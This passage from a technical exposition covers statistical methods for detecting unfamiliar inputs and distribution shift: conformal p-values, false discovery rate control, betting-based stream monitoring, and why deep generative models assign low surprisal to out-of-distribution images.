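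Even with exchangeable inputs, the guarantee holds on average over all familiar inputs, not for each kind separately. For the sensor whose readings vary more at night, a detector calibrated on a single set with equal numbers of day and night readings and a 1% threshold would flag about 1.85% of night readings and 0.14% of day readings.

### Guarantees for a particular calibration set

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but most deployed detectors have only one. If the threshold is the tenth-largest of 999 calibration surprisals, the false-alarm rate averages 1% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, as with a fixed table of draws.

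If there are no ties, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. This is because the true tail probabilities of the 999 surprisals behave like independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the false-alarm rate is the tenth smallest of them. About one calibration set in 20 gives a rate above 1.57%, and about one in 20 gives a rate below 0.54%. Bates and colleagues point out that the spread can be large even with more data. With 1,600 calibration inputs and a threshold of 1%, there is still about a 3% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%.

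A stricter threshold can protect against an unlucky calibration set. If the threshold is the sixth-largest of the 999 surprisals, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% for over 90% of calibration sets. This stricter threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.6%, but the detector also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs.

This works for one threshold chosen in advance. An analyst who reads the scores themselves, or tries several thresholds, needs a guarantee that holds for all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues construct one by choosing limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, if one draws n random numbers between 0 and 1 and sorts them, every number is below its limit with probability at least 1 − δ. They then replace each conformal p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is then at most t at every threshold t.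 This requires independent familiar inputs, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

The best-known limits come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It puts a band of constant width around the observed distribution of surprisals. With probability at least 1 − δ, no observed tail share differs from the true tail probability by more than

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 calibration inputs and 95% confidence, ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. That error is small enough for the middle of the distribution but too large to be useful in the far tail. If a new input is more surprising than all 10,000, its conformal score is 13.3 bits, but the band guarantees only 6.2 bits. Reducing ε to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion calibration inputs.

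The band is so wide in the tail because its width is the same everywhere and must be large enough for the middle of the distribution, where the observed shares vary most. At a rarity of 1 in 10,000, the share observed in 10,000 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the band's half-width.

Bates and colleagues therefore prefer limits that are tight for small p-values and loose for large ones, which rarely matter for detection. They obtain them from a generalized form of Simes' inequality, a result about sorted random numbers. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, the adjusted scores are:

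| Calibration inputs at least as surprising | Unadjusted score (bits) | Simes limits (bits) | DKW band (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

In the first row, the DKW band raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.04. (Bates and colleagues give a figure above 0.1, but their formula yields 0.04.) The Simes limits lower the highest possible score by about 2.2 bits, and this reduction hardly changes with the size of the calibration set. They are looser for larger p-values. For a single test at level α, the effective level stays below about three quarters of α even with unlimited data. Bates and colleagues reduce this loss by using simulation to combine the Simes limits with others that are tighter for larger p-values.

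### When the count gives the true rarity

Hyndman and Frazier use the DKW band for another purpose, to bound how rare an input really is under the reference distribution. Their bound requires the model to rank the most surprising inputs correctly. Above some level of model surprisal, the true surprisal must be a strictly increasing function of the model's surprisal, and inputs below that level must have true surprisals no larger than those of inputs above it.

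Under this condition, the count for an input above the level is the same with the model's surprisals as with the true ones. The observed share therefore estimates the input's true rarity, with an error inside the DKW band.

A threshold can control the false-alarm rate even when the model ranks inputs in the wrong order. Suppose that familiar data come from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at −4 and 4, and that a detector models them with a single normal distribution centred at 0. A conformal threshold of 1% still gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. But the model gives the value 0 the lowest possible surprisal and a rarity score of 0 bits, although its true rarity score is nearly 14 bits. The detector will therefore never flag an input in the gap between the two distributions.

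Hyndman and Frazier suggest comparing the inputs that two or more plausible models rank as most surprising. If the lists largely agree, the ranking probably doesn't depend much on the choice of model. This check is useful, but the lists can also agree because both models miss the same cluster.

### Controlling the share of alarms that are false

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate. If inputs arrive in batches, one can instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. This share counts as zero for a batch without alarms.

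The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values in a batch and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the target FDR. It flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs have p-values of 0.002 or less. If all 1,000 inputs were familiar, about two would have p-values this low, so roughly 10% of the 20 may be false alarms. With α = 0.1, the procedure flags at least these 20. Whether it flags an input therefore depends on the rest of the batch.

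Conformal p-values in a batch depend on each other because they share a calibration set. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates, if the calibration scores happen to be low, all the new inputs look more unusual. Bates and colleagues showed that, without ties, the p-values of any two familiar inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). They also proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR at or below α under this kind of positive dependence.

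Fisher's test, which checks whether a batch contains any unfamiliar inputs, raises too many false alarms when the p-values are correlated. The test adds up the logarithms of the p-values, which amounts to adding up the rarity scores. The correlation between any two p-values is tiny, but a large batch has so many pairs that the combined effect is large. In large samples with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or higher. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected threshold that brings the average rate back to the intended level.

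FDR control, too, is an average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues compared ordinary conformal p-values with adjusted ones, which are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, on seven real datasets. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, a common anomaly detector, and used batches in which 10% of inputs were unfamiliar. The target FDR was 20%. The table gives the FDR at the 90th percentile of calibration sets and the average detection rate for five of the datasets:

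| Dataset | FDR, ordinary | FDR, adjusted | Detection rate, ordinary | Detection rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

With ordinary p-values, the average FDR was close to 20% on all five datasets, but it could be well above that with an unlucky calibration set. On three of the datasets, adjusting the p-values removed few detections if the detector separated the inputs well, but most of them if it did not. On the other two, the detector found almost nothing with either kind of p-value.

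The FDR is an average over batches, but an analyst usually wants to know what share of today's alarms are false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on that share. If no scores tie, the joint distribution of the p-values of familiar inputs is the same for every dataset and every score, so it can be simulated. The simulations give a curve that limits how many familiar inputs have p-values below each threshold. The limit holds at all thresholds at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

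Suppose the curve allows at most 10 familiar inputs to have a p-value of 0.005 or less, and 50 inputs in the batch have one that low. Then, with 90% confidence, at most 20% of the 50 alarms are false. Because the bound covers every threshold, the analyst can choose one after seeing the results. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee doesn't allow this, so it no longer holds if the analyst raises α from 0.05 to 0.1 because the first attempt found too little. In experiments, Song and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds than those based on DKW-type inequalities.

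### When the calibration set is too small to find anything

A procedure that never raises an alarm has an FDR of zero. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, examine how easily a valid detector can end up close to this. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag k inputs only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m.

With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and α = 0.1, the procedure must flag at least 10 inputs or none. If the batch contains 10 unfamiliar inputs and all of them outscore every familiar one, the procedure always flags them. If it contains only five, the average detection rate is 3.1%, even when all five outscore every familiar input, because the procedure can detect them only when enough familiar inputs also have very low p-values. Using the Simes limits at 90% confidence raises the minimum from 10 flagged inputs to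 46.

These limits depend only on n, m and α, so one can check them before deployment. Reliably finding one unfamiliar input in a batch of a million, with α = 0.1, takes about 10 million calibration inputs. Even a large enough calibration set doesn't guarantee detection. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in detection rate, because detection here depends only on their performance at very low false-alarm rates.

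Randomization can get around the smallest p-value. If A calibration scores are larger than the new one and E are equal to it, the randomized p-value is

(A + (E + 1)U) / (n + 1),

where U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. An input that outscores all 1,000 calibration inputs then gets a random value between 0 and about 0.001. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR with these p-values, even if many scores tie.

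In the example with five perfectly separated inputs, randomization would let the procedure flag at least one of them in about half of all batches. But chance decides which ones, so a second run on the same batch could give a different result. Deng and Fu show that giving the smallest random numbers to the inputs with the highest scores can invalidate the p-value of even a single familiar input. They also conclude that randomization is generally no substitute for more calibration data, because it fills the gaps between the possible p-values without adding information about the tail.

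## Testing a stream of inputs for distribution shift

A shift can consist entirely of inputs that are each only mildly unusual. Suppose again that night scenes make up 5% of a road camera's reference images and 40% of its December images, and that the model gives every night scene a lower density than every day scene. The night scenes are then the rarest 5% of reference images, so each scores at least 4.3 bits, but only one in 51 reaches a threshold of 10 bits. A detector with that threshold has a 46% chance of flagging none of the first 100 December images. But about 40 of those images score at least 4.3 bits. The reference distribution would produce about 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the excess is 16 standard deviations.

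### How a shift changes the mean surprisal

The simplest way to combine many surprisals is to average them. Suppose that the model is p but the inputs now come from q. Writing −log p(x) as −log q(x) + log(q(x)/p(x)) and averaging over q gives

E_q[−log p(X)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of q, the mean surprisal under q of draws from q. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over draws from q. It is never negative and is zero only if q and p are the same.

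Inputs from p have a mean surprisal of H(p), so a shift to q changes the mean by H(q) − H(p) + KL(q‖p). The divergence always raises the mean, but a drop in entropy can cancel or outweigh it. With the standard normal as the model, all three results are possible:

| Distribution of the inputs | Entropy (nats) | Divergence (nats) | Mean surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
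| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| Uniform between −1.73 and 1.73 | 1.24 | 0.18 | 1.42 |

The uniform distribution leaves the mean surprisal unchanged because it has the same mean and variance as the model. Surprisal under a Gaussian is a quadratic function of the input, so its average depends only on the mean and covariance of q. Any non-Gaussian distribution that matches the model in both therefore has the same mean surprisal as the model. A detector for single inputs does no better in this example, because no value between −1.73 and 1.73 scores above 3.6 bits.

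A test that compares the whole distribution of surprisals could still detect this shift, because their standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.45 nats. But no test on surprisals can detect a shift that leaves their distribution unchanged. For example, if a fault removes the minus sign from a sensor's negative readings, each reading keeps the same surprisal, although the divergence is 0.69 nats.

When the model is imperfect, the baseline should be the average surprisal of familiar inputs, because even their average differs from the model's entropy, H(p).

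### The typical set and the batch typicality test

In the formal definition, which goes back to Claude Shannon, the typical set contains every sequence of N inputs whose average surprisal is within a small ε of H(p), the expected surprisal of a single input drawn from p. By the law of large numbers, almost every long sequence of independent draws from p is typical. A single input made up of thousands of independent values behaves like a long sequence, so almost every such input is typical too.

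A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at zero. But the volume at a given distance from zero grows as the 3,071st power of that distance. The falling density and growing volume balance near a radius of √3,072, or about 55, and nearly all draws have a radius between 53 and 58. Their surprisal averages 4,359 nats, with a standard deviation of 39. At zero, the surprisal is only 2,823 nats, 39 standard deviations below the average. The rarity score there is 0, even though the model will practically never produce an input near that point.

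Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that flags average surprisals that are too low as well as too high. Their motive was that some image models assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. The test works on batches of M inputs:

1. Train a generative model on familiar inputs, keeping some aside for validation.
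2. Average the surprisals of the training inputs to estimate the entropy.
3. Draw many batches of M inputs, with replacement, from the validation set. For each batch, compute the absolute gap between its average surprisal and the entropy estimate.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these gaps.
5. Flag a new batch if its gap exceeds the threshold.

In preliminary experiments, step 2 worked markedly better with training inputs than with samples from the model, as one would expect from an imperfect model. The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow, a normalizing flow:

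| Training images | Unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test flagged at most 2% of familiar batches in these experiments. An ordinary t-test on the surprisals did about as well, so most of the improvement came from averaging and from testing in both directions.

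The identity for the mean explains the failures. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, CIFAR images had almost the same average surprisal as new faces, so no threshold could separate them. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing had the same problem with pictures of letters. At every batch size, the test flagged 1% of the letter batches, a lower rate than for the clothing batches. When the training set was CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from the similar CIFAR-100.

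The results at M = 2 suggest that the test is weak on individual inputs. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet made typicality work for single inputs from general distributions. One reason it gives is that the typical set is hard to define usefully beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components.

### Why repeating a test inflates false alarms

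A batch test uses a fixed number of inputs, but a deployed system keeps receiving new ones. Suppose an operator tests each day's inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If nothing shifts and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year. Testing at 1%/365 a day would limit the yearly chance to 1%, but the operator would have to fix the monitoring period in advance, and weak evidence from one day wouldn't carry over to the next.

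Pooling all inputs so far and retesting them every day keeps the evidence from earlier days, but it eventually causes a false alarm. Even if the distribution never changes, random fluctuations will at some point push the pooled average past the threshold for any fixed significance level.

### Betting against the familiar distribution

Betting gives a test that an operator can check after every input, for as long as the system runs. Fischer and Ramdas used the same idea to stop sampling early for a single input. Here a gambler starts with one dollar and bets, before each new input, on its p-value. If the inputs are familiar, independent p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fair bet is one that multiplies the gambler's wealth by

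1 + η(p − ½),

where η is between −2 and 2. The gambler must choose η before seeing p but can use all earlier p-values to do so. With η = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. A positive η pays off when p-values are high, so the gambler can also profit from inputs with unusually low surprisals.

The running product of these factors is a test martingale, meaning that it starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value equal to its current value as long as the distribution has not shifted. The detector raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. If there is no shift, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, by Ville's inequality.

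To see why, suppose that the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 1/α, or after T inputs, whichever comes first. Every bet is fair, so the expected wealth at that point is the starting wealth, 1. If the gambler reaches 1/α with probability π, the expected wealth is at least π/α. So π/α is at most 1, which means π is at most α. This bound holds for every T, so it also holds without a time limit.

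### The problem with sharing one calibration set

Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent, which makes these bets unfair, just as it invalidates Fisher's test. A gambler who learns whether the p-values run high or low can make money even without a shift. With n calibration inputs, the average p-value typically misses ½ by about 1/√(12n), and the best bet then earns roughly 1/(2n) nats per input. For n = 100, the gambler would reach 20 dollars, the alarm level for α = 0.05, after about 600 familiar inputs. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, confirmed in simulations that the false alarm rate exceeds α, most severely with small calibration sets.

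In 2003, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the original remedy, which adds each new input to the reference set after scoring it. With random tie-breaking, the p-values are then independent and uniform as long as the stream stays exchangeable. But after a shift, the reference set fills up with shifted inputs, so later ones look increasingly ordinary.

Shaer and colleagues keep the calibration set fixed and charge the gambler for its possible error. Their factor, before a rescaling, is

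1 + η(p − ½) − |η|ε,

where ε is the half-width of the DKW band. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence in the band, ε is 0.039, so the gambler profits only if the average p-value differs from ½ by more than that. For at least 90% of calibration sets, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α. Averaged over all calibration sets, the bound is looser. With α = 5%, it comes to 14.5%.

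The charge is high for small sets. With 20 calibration inputs, ε is 0.27. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid it by calculating the exact odds. The n calibration scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. If N_j of the first t − 1 stream inputs fell in gap j, a familiar next input falls there with probability

(1 + N_j)/(n + t).

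With nine calibration inputs, the first new input has a 1/10 chance of scoring above all nine. If it does, the next input has a 2/11 chance of also scoring above all nine, because the first result suggests that such high scores are more likely than initially estimated. Bets at these odds are exactly fair, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α.

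The calibration set still limits detection. An endless stream can provide complete information about its own distribution, but none about the reference distribution. Kuang and Xia prove that this limits every method whose false-alarm guarantee holds for all distributions. With 20 calibration inputs and α = 5%, no such method can have more than a 72% chance of ever detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a normal distribution.

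They also show that detection depends heavily on the choice of bet. Bets on the average p-value almost never detected a change in the scores from a standard normal distribution to one with standard deviation 1.5, because high and low p-values became more common by the same amount and the average stayed the same. A bet on the distance of p-values from ½ detected it almost every time within 1,000 inputs. Splitting the initial dollar equally between the two bets covers shifts in both the average and the spread of the p-values, and reduces wealth by at most a factor of 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with putting the whole dollar on the better bet.

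### How long detection takes

If the gambler knew q and p exactly, the best factor for an input x would be q(x)/p(x). Its average over draws from p is 1, so the bet is fair. After a shift to q, the logarithm of the wealth grows by KL(q‖p) nats per input on average, and the wealth reaches 1/α after about

ln(1/α) / KL(q‖p)

inputs. With α = 0.001 and a divergence of 0.1 nats, that is 6.9/0.1, or 69 inputs. For a normal distribution, 0.1 nats corresponds to a shift in the mean of 0.45 standard deviations. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 23 inputs to the delay, but a divergence of 0.01 nats would make it ten times longer. A gambler who sees only a score, such as surprisal, can't do better than this and usually does worse, because the score discards information about the input.

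This estimate assumes that the shift happens at the start. A gambler who bets on every input while waiting for a shift goes broke. With η = −1, the gambler's log wealth falls by an average of 0.045 nats per familiar input, or 45 nats over 1,000 inputs. If a shift then spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 0.6, log wealth rises by an average of 0.17 nats per input. The gambler needs about 260 inputs to win back the losses and another 40 to reach 1,000 dollars.

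*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the initial dollar among many gamblers. One gambler starts betting at each input and holds cash until then. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost no money on the familiar inputs, but begins with a tiny stake. After 1,000 familiar inputs, that stake is about 1/69,000 of a dollar, which adds 11 nats to the required winnings. At 0.1 nats per input, the total delay for a gambler who knew q would be about 180 inputs, or about 260 after a million familiar inputs.

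The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the waiting time. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even one that is given both distributions. Their algorithm uses a lot of memory on long streams, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of inputs.

The delay need not grow at all under a weaker guarantee, which sets a minimum average run length. The average run length is the average number of inputs before the first false alarm. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a new gambler enters with one dollar at every input, and the detector raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches c dollars. Without a shift, their expected total wealth grows by one dollar per input, so the average run length is at least c. A false alarm may still be certain to happen eventually. A system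 that handles 10,000 inputs a day with an average run length of 20,000 would raise a false alarm about every two days.

### Experiments on image and text streams

Most experiments use ordinary images followed by artificially corrupted ones. Liu and colleagues scored each image by the entropy of the label probabilities from a pretrained image classifier. With 1,000 calibration images, 8,000 clean images before the corruption and α = 5%, their method took a median of 51 images to detect the corruption, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. On synthetic data with corruption from the start, the methods were about equally fast.

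Kuang and Xia tested much smaller calibration sets on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of severe corruption, starting at the first image. The table gives the number of images each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts at α = 5%:

| Calibration images | Exact odds | Growing reference set | Fixed set with DKW charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
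| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

Exact odds are clearly the better choice for small calibration sets and early shifts. For late shifts, restarting is better in theory, because the delay bound that Kuang and Xia prove grows with the square root of the waiting time. The experiments also provide little evidence about surprisal, because all of them used classifier entropy as the score, and severe corruptions are far easier to detect than most changes in image content.

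A fixed score detects only shifts that change the score's distribution. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the gambler use the earlier inputs to build a new score before each new input. The score can be a classifier trained on numerical representations of the inputs, or a concept that a language model proposes. The gambler bets on the difference between the new input's score and the average score of the calibration inputs. In tests on three real datasets, including one from an AI scribe deployed in a clinic, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. Concepts from a language model worked best when the shift affected only a few describable features.

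The guarantee is on the average run length, and it is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 calibration inputs were enough for effective control in practice. The gambler must not see the calibration inputs when inventing scores, since it could then fit the scores to peculiarities of those inputs.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Even a true alarm doesn't mean the deployed model has got worse. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If its patients become younger, its predictions may improve, because young patients are common in the training data and their risk is easier to predict. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would make the same system unsafe without changing the patients' ages.

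WATCH runs two betting tests at once. One monitors only the inputs, and the other monitors the model's errors, so it needs the true outputs. When the input test detects a shift, the error test starts to reweight its calibration set to match the new inputs. For instance, if patients under 30 become twice as common, each calibration patient under 30 counts roughly twice as much. If the error test still raises an alarm, reweighting could not account for the errors, probably because the inputs have moved too far from the calibration data. If the error test raises an alarm when the input test has not detected a shift, the relationship between inputs and outputs has probably changed.

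On medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues simulated a shift that left the model's prediction intervals at least as reliable as intended. A standard betting test still raised an alarm, but WATCH adapted to the shift and raised none. On CIFAR-10 images, WATCH raised no alarm for mild brightening but did raise one when 70% of the images had the most severe brightening.

They also simulated changes in the relationship between inputs and outputs on three datasets. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH detected the changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs, while an earlier method that tracks how often prediction intervals miss the true value took 537, 603 and 803. The advantage shrank when the limit was instead an average run length of 20,000 inputs before a false alarm. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 inputs, and the earlier method took 111, 154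 and 193. The first versions of the paper omitted a condition needed for the weighted p-values to be independent. The corrected theorem includes the condition, which holds in these experiments.

A more direct approach defines harm as a rise in the model's average loss. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate this loss from a few true labels and many synthetic ones from another model. For example, suppose the deployed model disagrees with 6% of the synthetic labels on unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, it disagrees with 5% of the synthetic labels but 9% of the true ones. Adding this 4-point difference to the 6% gives an estimated error rate of 10%. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the synthetic labels are. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on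 the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance.

Averaging errors since deployment makes late failures slow to show up. If a model's error rate is 5% for 10,000 time steps and then jumps to 25%, the running average needs another 3,333 steps to reach 10%, even if every error is known. Monitoring is also possible without any true labels, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it requires assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check.

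When labels arrive late, an operator can instead reproduce the shift on older data whose labels are known. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for changes in the population and for faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. Either can cause the same shift in the data, but only a fault needs repair. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and how much a repair would help.

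## When unfamiliar inputs receive ordinary scores

A detector can keep its false-alarm guarantee and still miss inputs that are obviously unfamiliar. The best-known examples come from image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains clothing photographs, and found that it assigned lower surprisals to handwritten digits than to new clothing photographs. When they trained Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, it assigned lower surprisals to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images.

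| Training images | Test images | Average surprisal (bits per value) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.77 |

The average house-number image has a total surprisal about 3,300 bits lower than the average CIFAR-10 image. The reversal also occurred with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with Glow models trained on celebrity faces and ImageNet. It does not occur when a Glow is trained on house numbers, which gives CIFAR-10 images the higher surprisals. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models hardly changed the gap. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

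Converting surprisal to rarity doesn't help, because it keeps inputs in the same order. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) repeated the test with a modern continuous flow. Its surprisal separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.105, so the average rarity of a house number, measured against familiar images, is about 0.895. An input with that rarity scores 0.16 bits, whereas familiar inputs average 1.44 bits. A one-sided score therefore ranks house numbers as less anomalous than the familiar data.

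The 150 highest surprisals in the two test sets all belonged to CIFAR-10 images. A threshold that flags only those 150 has a false-alarm rate of 1.5% and catches none of the 26,032 house-number images. Flagging 1.5% of all images at random would catch about 390 of them.

### Narrow data under a broad model

Inputs that vary little can have low surprisals under a model of more varied data, because their low entropy can outweigh their divergence from the model. Nalisnick and colleagues describe house-number images as sitting inside CIFAR-10. They found that the house-number pixels have roughly the same averages as CIFAR-10 pixels but 11% to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel.

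For flows whose volume correction is the same for every input, they approximated the gap in average log-likelihood between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images as

(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are the differences in variance for the colour channels, the a's depend on the flow's weights, and σ² is the variance of the latent distribution. The squared a's can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever weights the flow learns. It also implies that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood, and fading did so for both datasets.

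The derivation assumes that pixels are uncorrelated and that both datasets have the same mean. It also doesn't cover the standard Glow, whose volume correction varies between inputs. In that model, house numbers had slightly lower latent densities than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their volume corrections were large enough to give them higher overall densities.

### Local detail and plain backgrounds

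A second explanation is that most of an input's surprisal comes from properties that have little to do with whether it is familiar. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an autoregressive model on DNA from known classes of bacteria. Its likelihood detected new classes with an AUROC of only 0.626 and depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be the same in unrelated bacteria. Plain backgrounds have a similar effect on the likelihood of images. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found more generally that simpler images, which compress to smaller files, receive higher likelihoods.

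Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced this to the way flows process images. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels, x₁, unchanged and transforms the others, x₂:

y = (x₂ + t(x₁)) · exp(s(x₁)).

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from x₁. The volume correction is the sum of the s values, so a large s raises the likelihood. But it also pushes y away from zero, where the latent density is highest, unless t nearly cancels x₂. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the network can predict the pixels in x₂ from those in x₁. If its prediction errors shrink to a tenth of their size, s can grow by ln 10, which adds 3.3 bits of log-likelihood per predicted pixel.

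In the usual checkerboard arrangement, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. The network can predict a hidden pixel using little more than the rule that neighbouring pixels look alike, which holds for digits as well as clothes. A network trained only on clothing predicted the pixels of digits accurately, and s was largest in plain areas.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the top or bottom half of the image, which removed the neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted badly, but it also encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used this to reconstruct the top half. This worked even for digits, although the bottom of an unfamiliar symbol isn't enough to guess its top.

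They tried to block both routes. One modification forced information through three layers before it could help predict the part of the image it came from. The other passed the network's calculations through a bottleneck. With either change, flows trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. For flows trained on celebrity faces, both changes narrowed the gap between house numbers and faces, but with the bottleneck, house numbers still had a slightly higher average likelihood.

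Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNNs and VAEs have none and fail too. A PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from earlier ones, so it may fail for a similar reason, but these experiments tested only flows.

### How small an error is enough

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to estimation error. They argue that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even with unlimited samples. If so, a house number's true density is zero, and any positive density the model assigns it is an error.

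In their example, a small error is enough to give unfamiliar images ordinary scores. The reference distribution consists of a million equally likely images, and there are 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones and spreads it evenly. Each unfamiliar image now has a probability of one in a million, while each familiar image has 1% less than that. The model still generates familiar images 99% of the time, and their surprisal is only 0.015 bits too high. With 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to give each one the same one-in-a-million probability.

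For real images, the error can be far smaller. A Glow trained on house numbers gives them an average surprisal of about 6,319 bits, so their entropy is at most about 6,319 bits. Very roughly, there are at most 2⁶³¹⁹ typical house-number images, each with a probability of about 2⁻⁷³³⁹ under the CIFAR-10 model. Their total probability is at most about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. The model will never generate one, and no test on familiar images could reveal an error this small.

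Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent such errors. It heavily penalises a model for giving a training image too little probability, but barely penalises it for placing stray probability elsewhere. Relatedly, Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of images outside the training data, there is another density that agrees with the first on every training image but is as high as one likes on that set.

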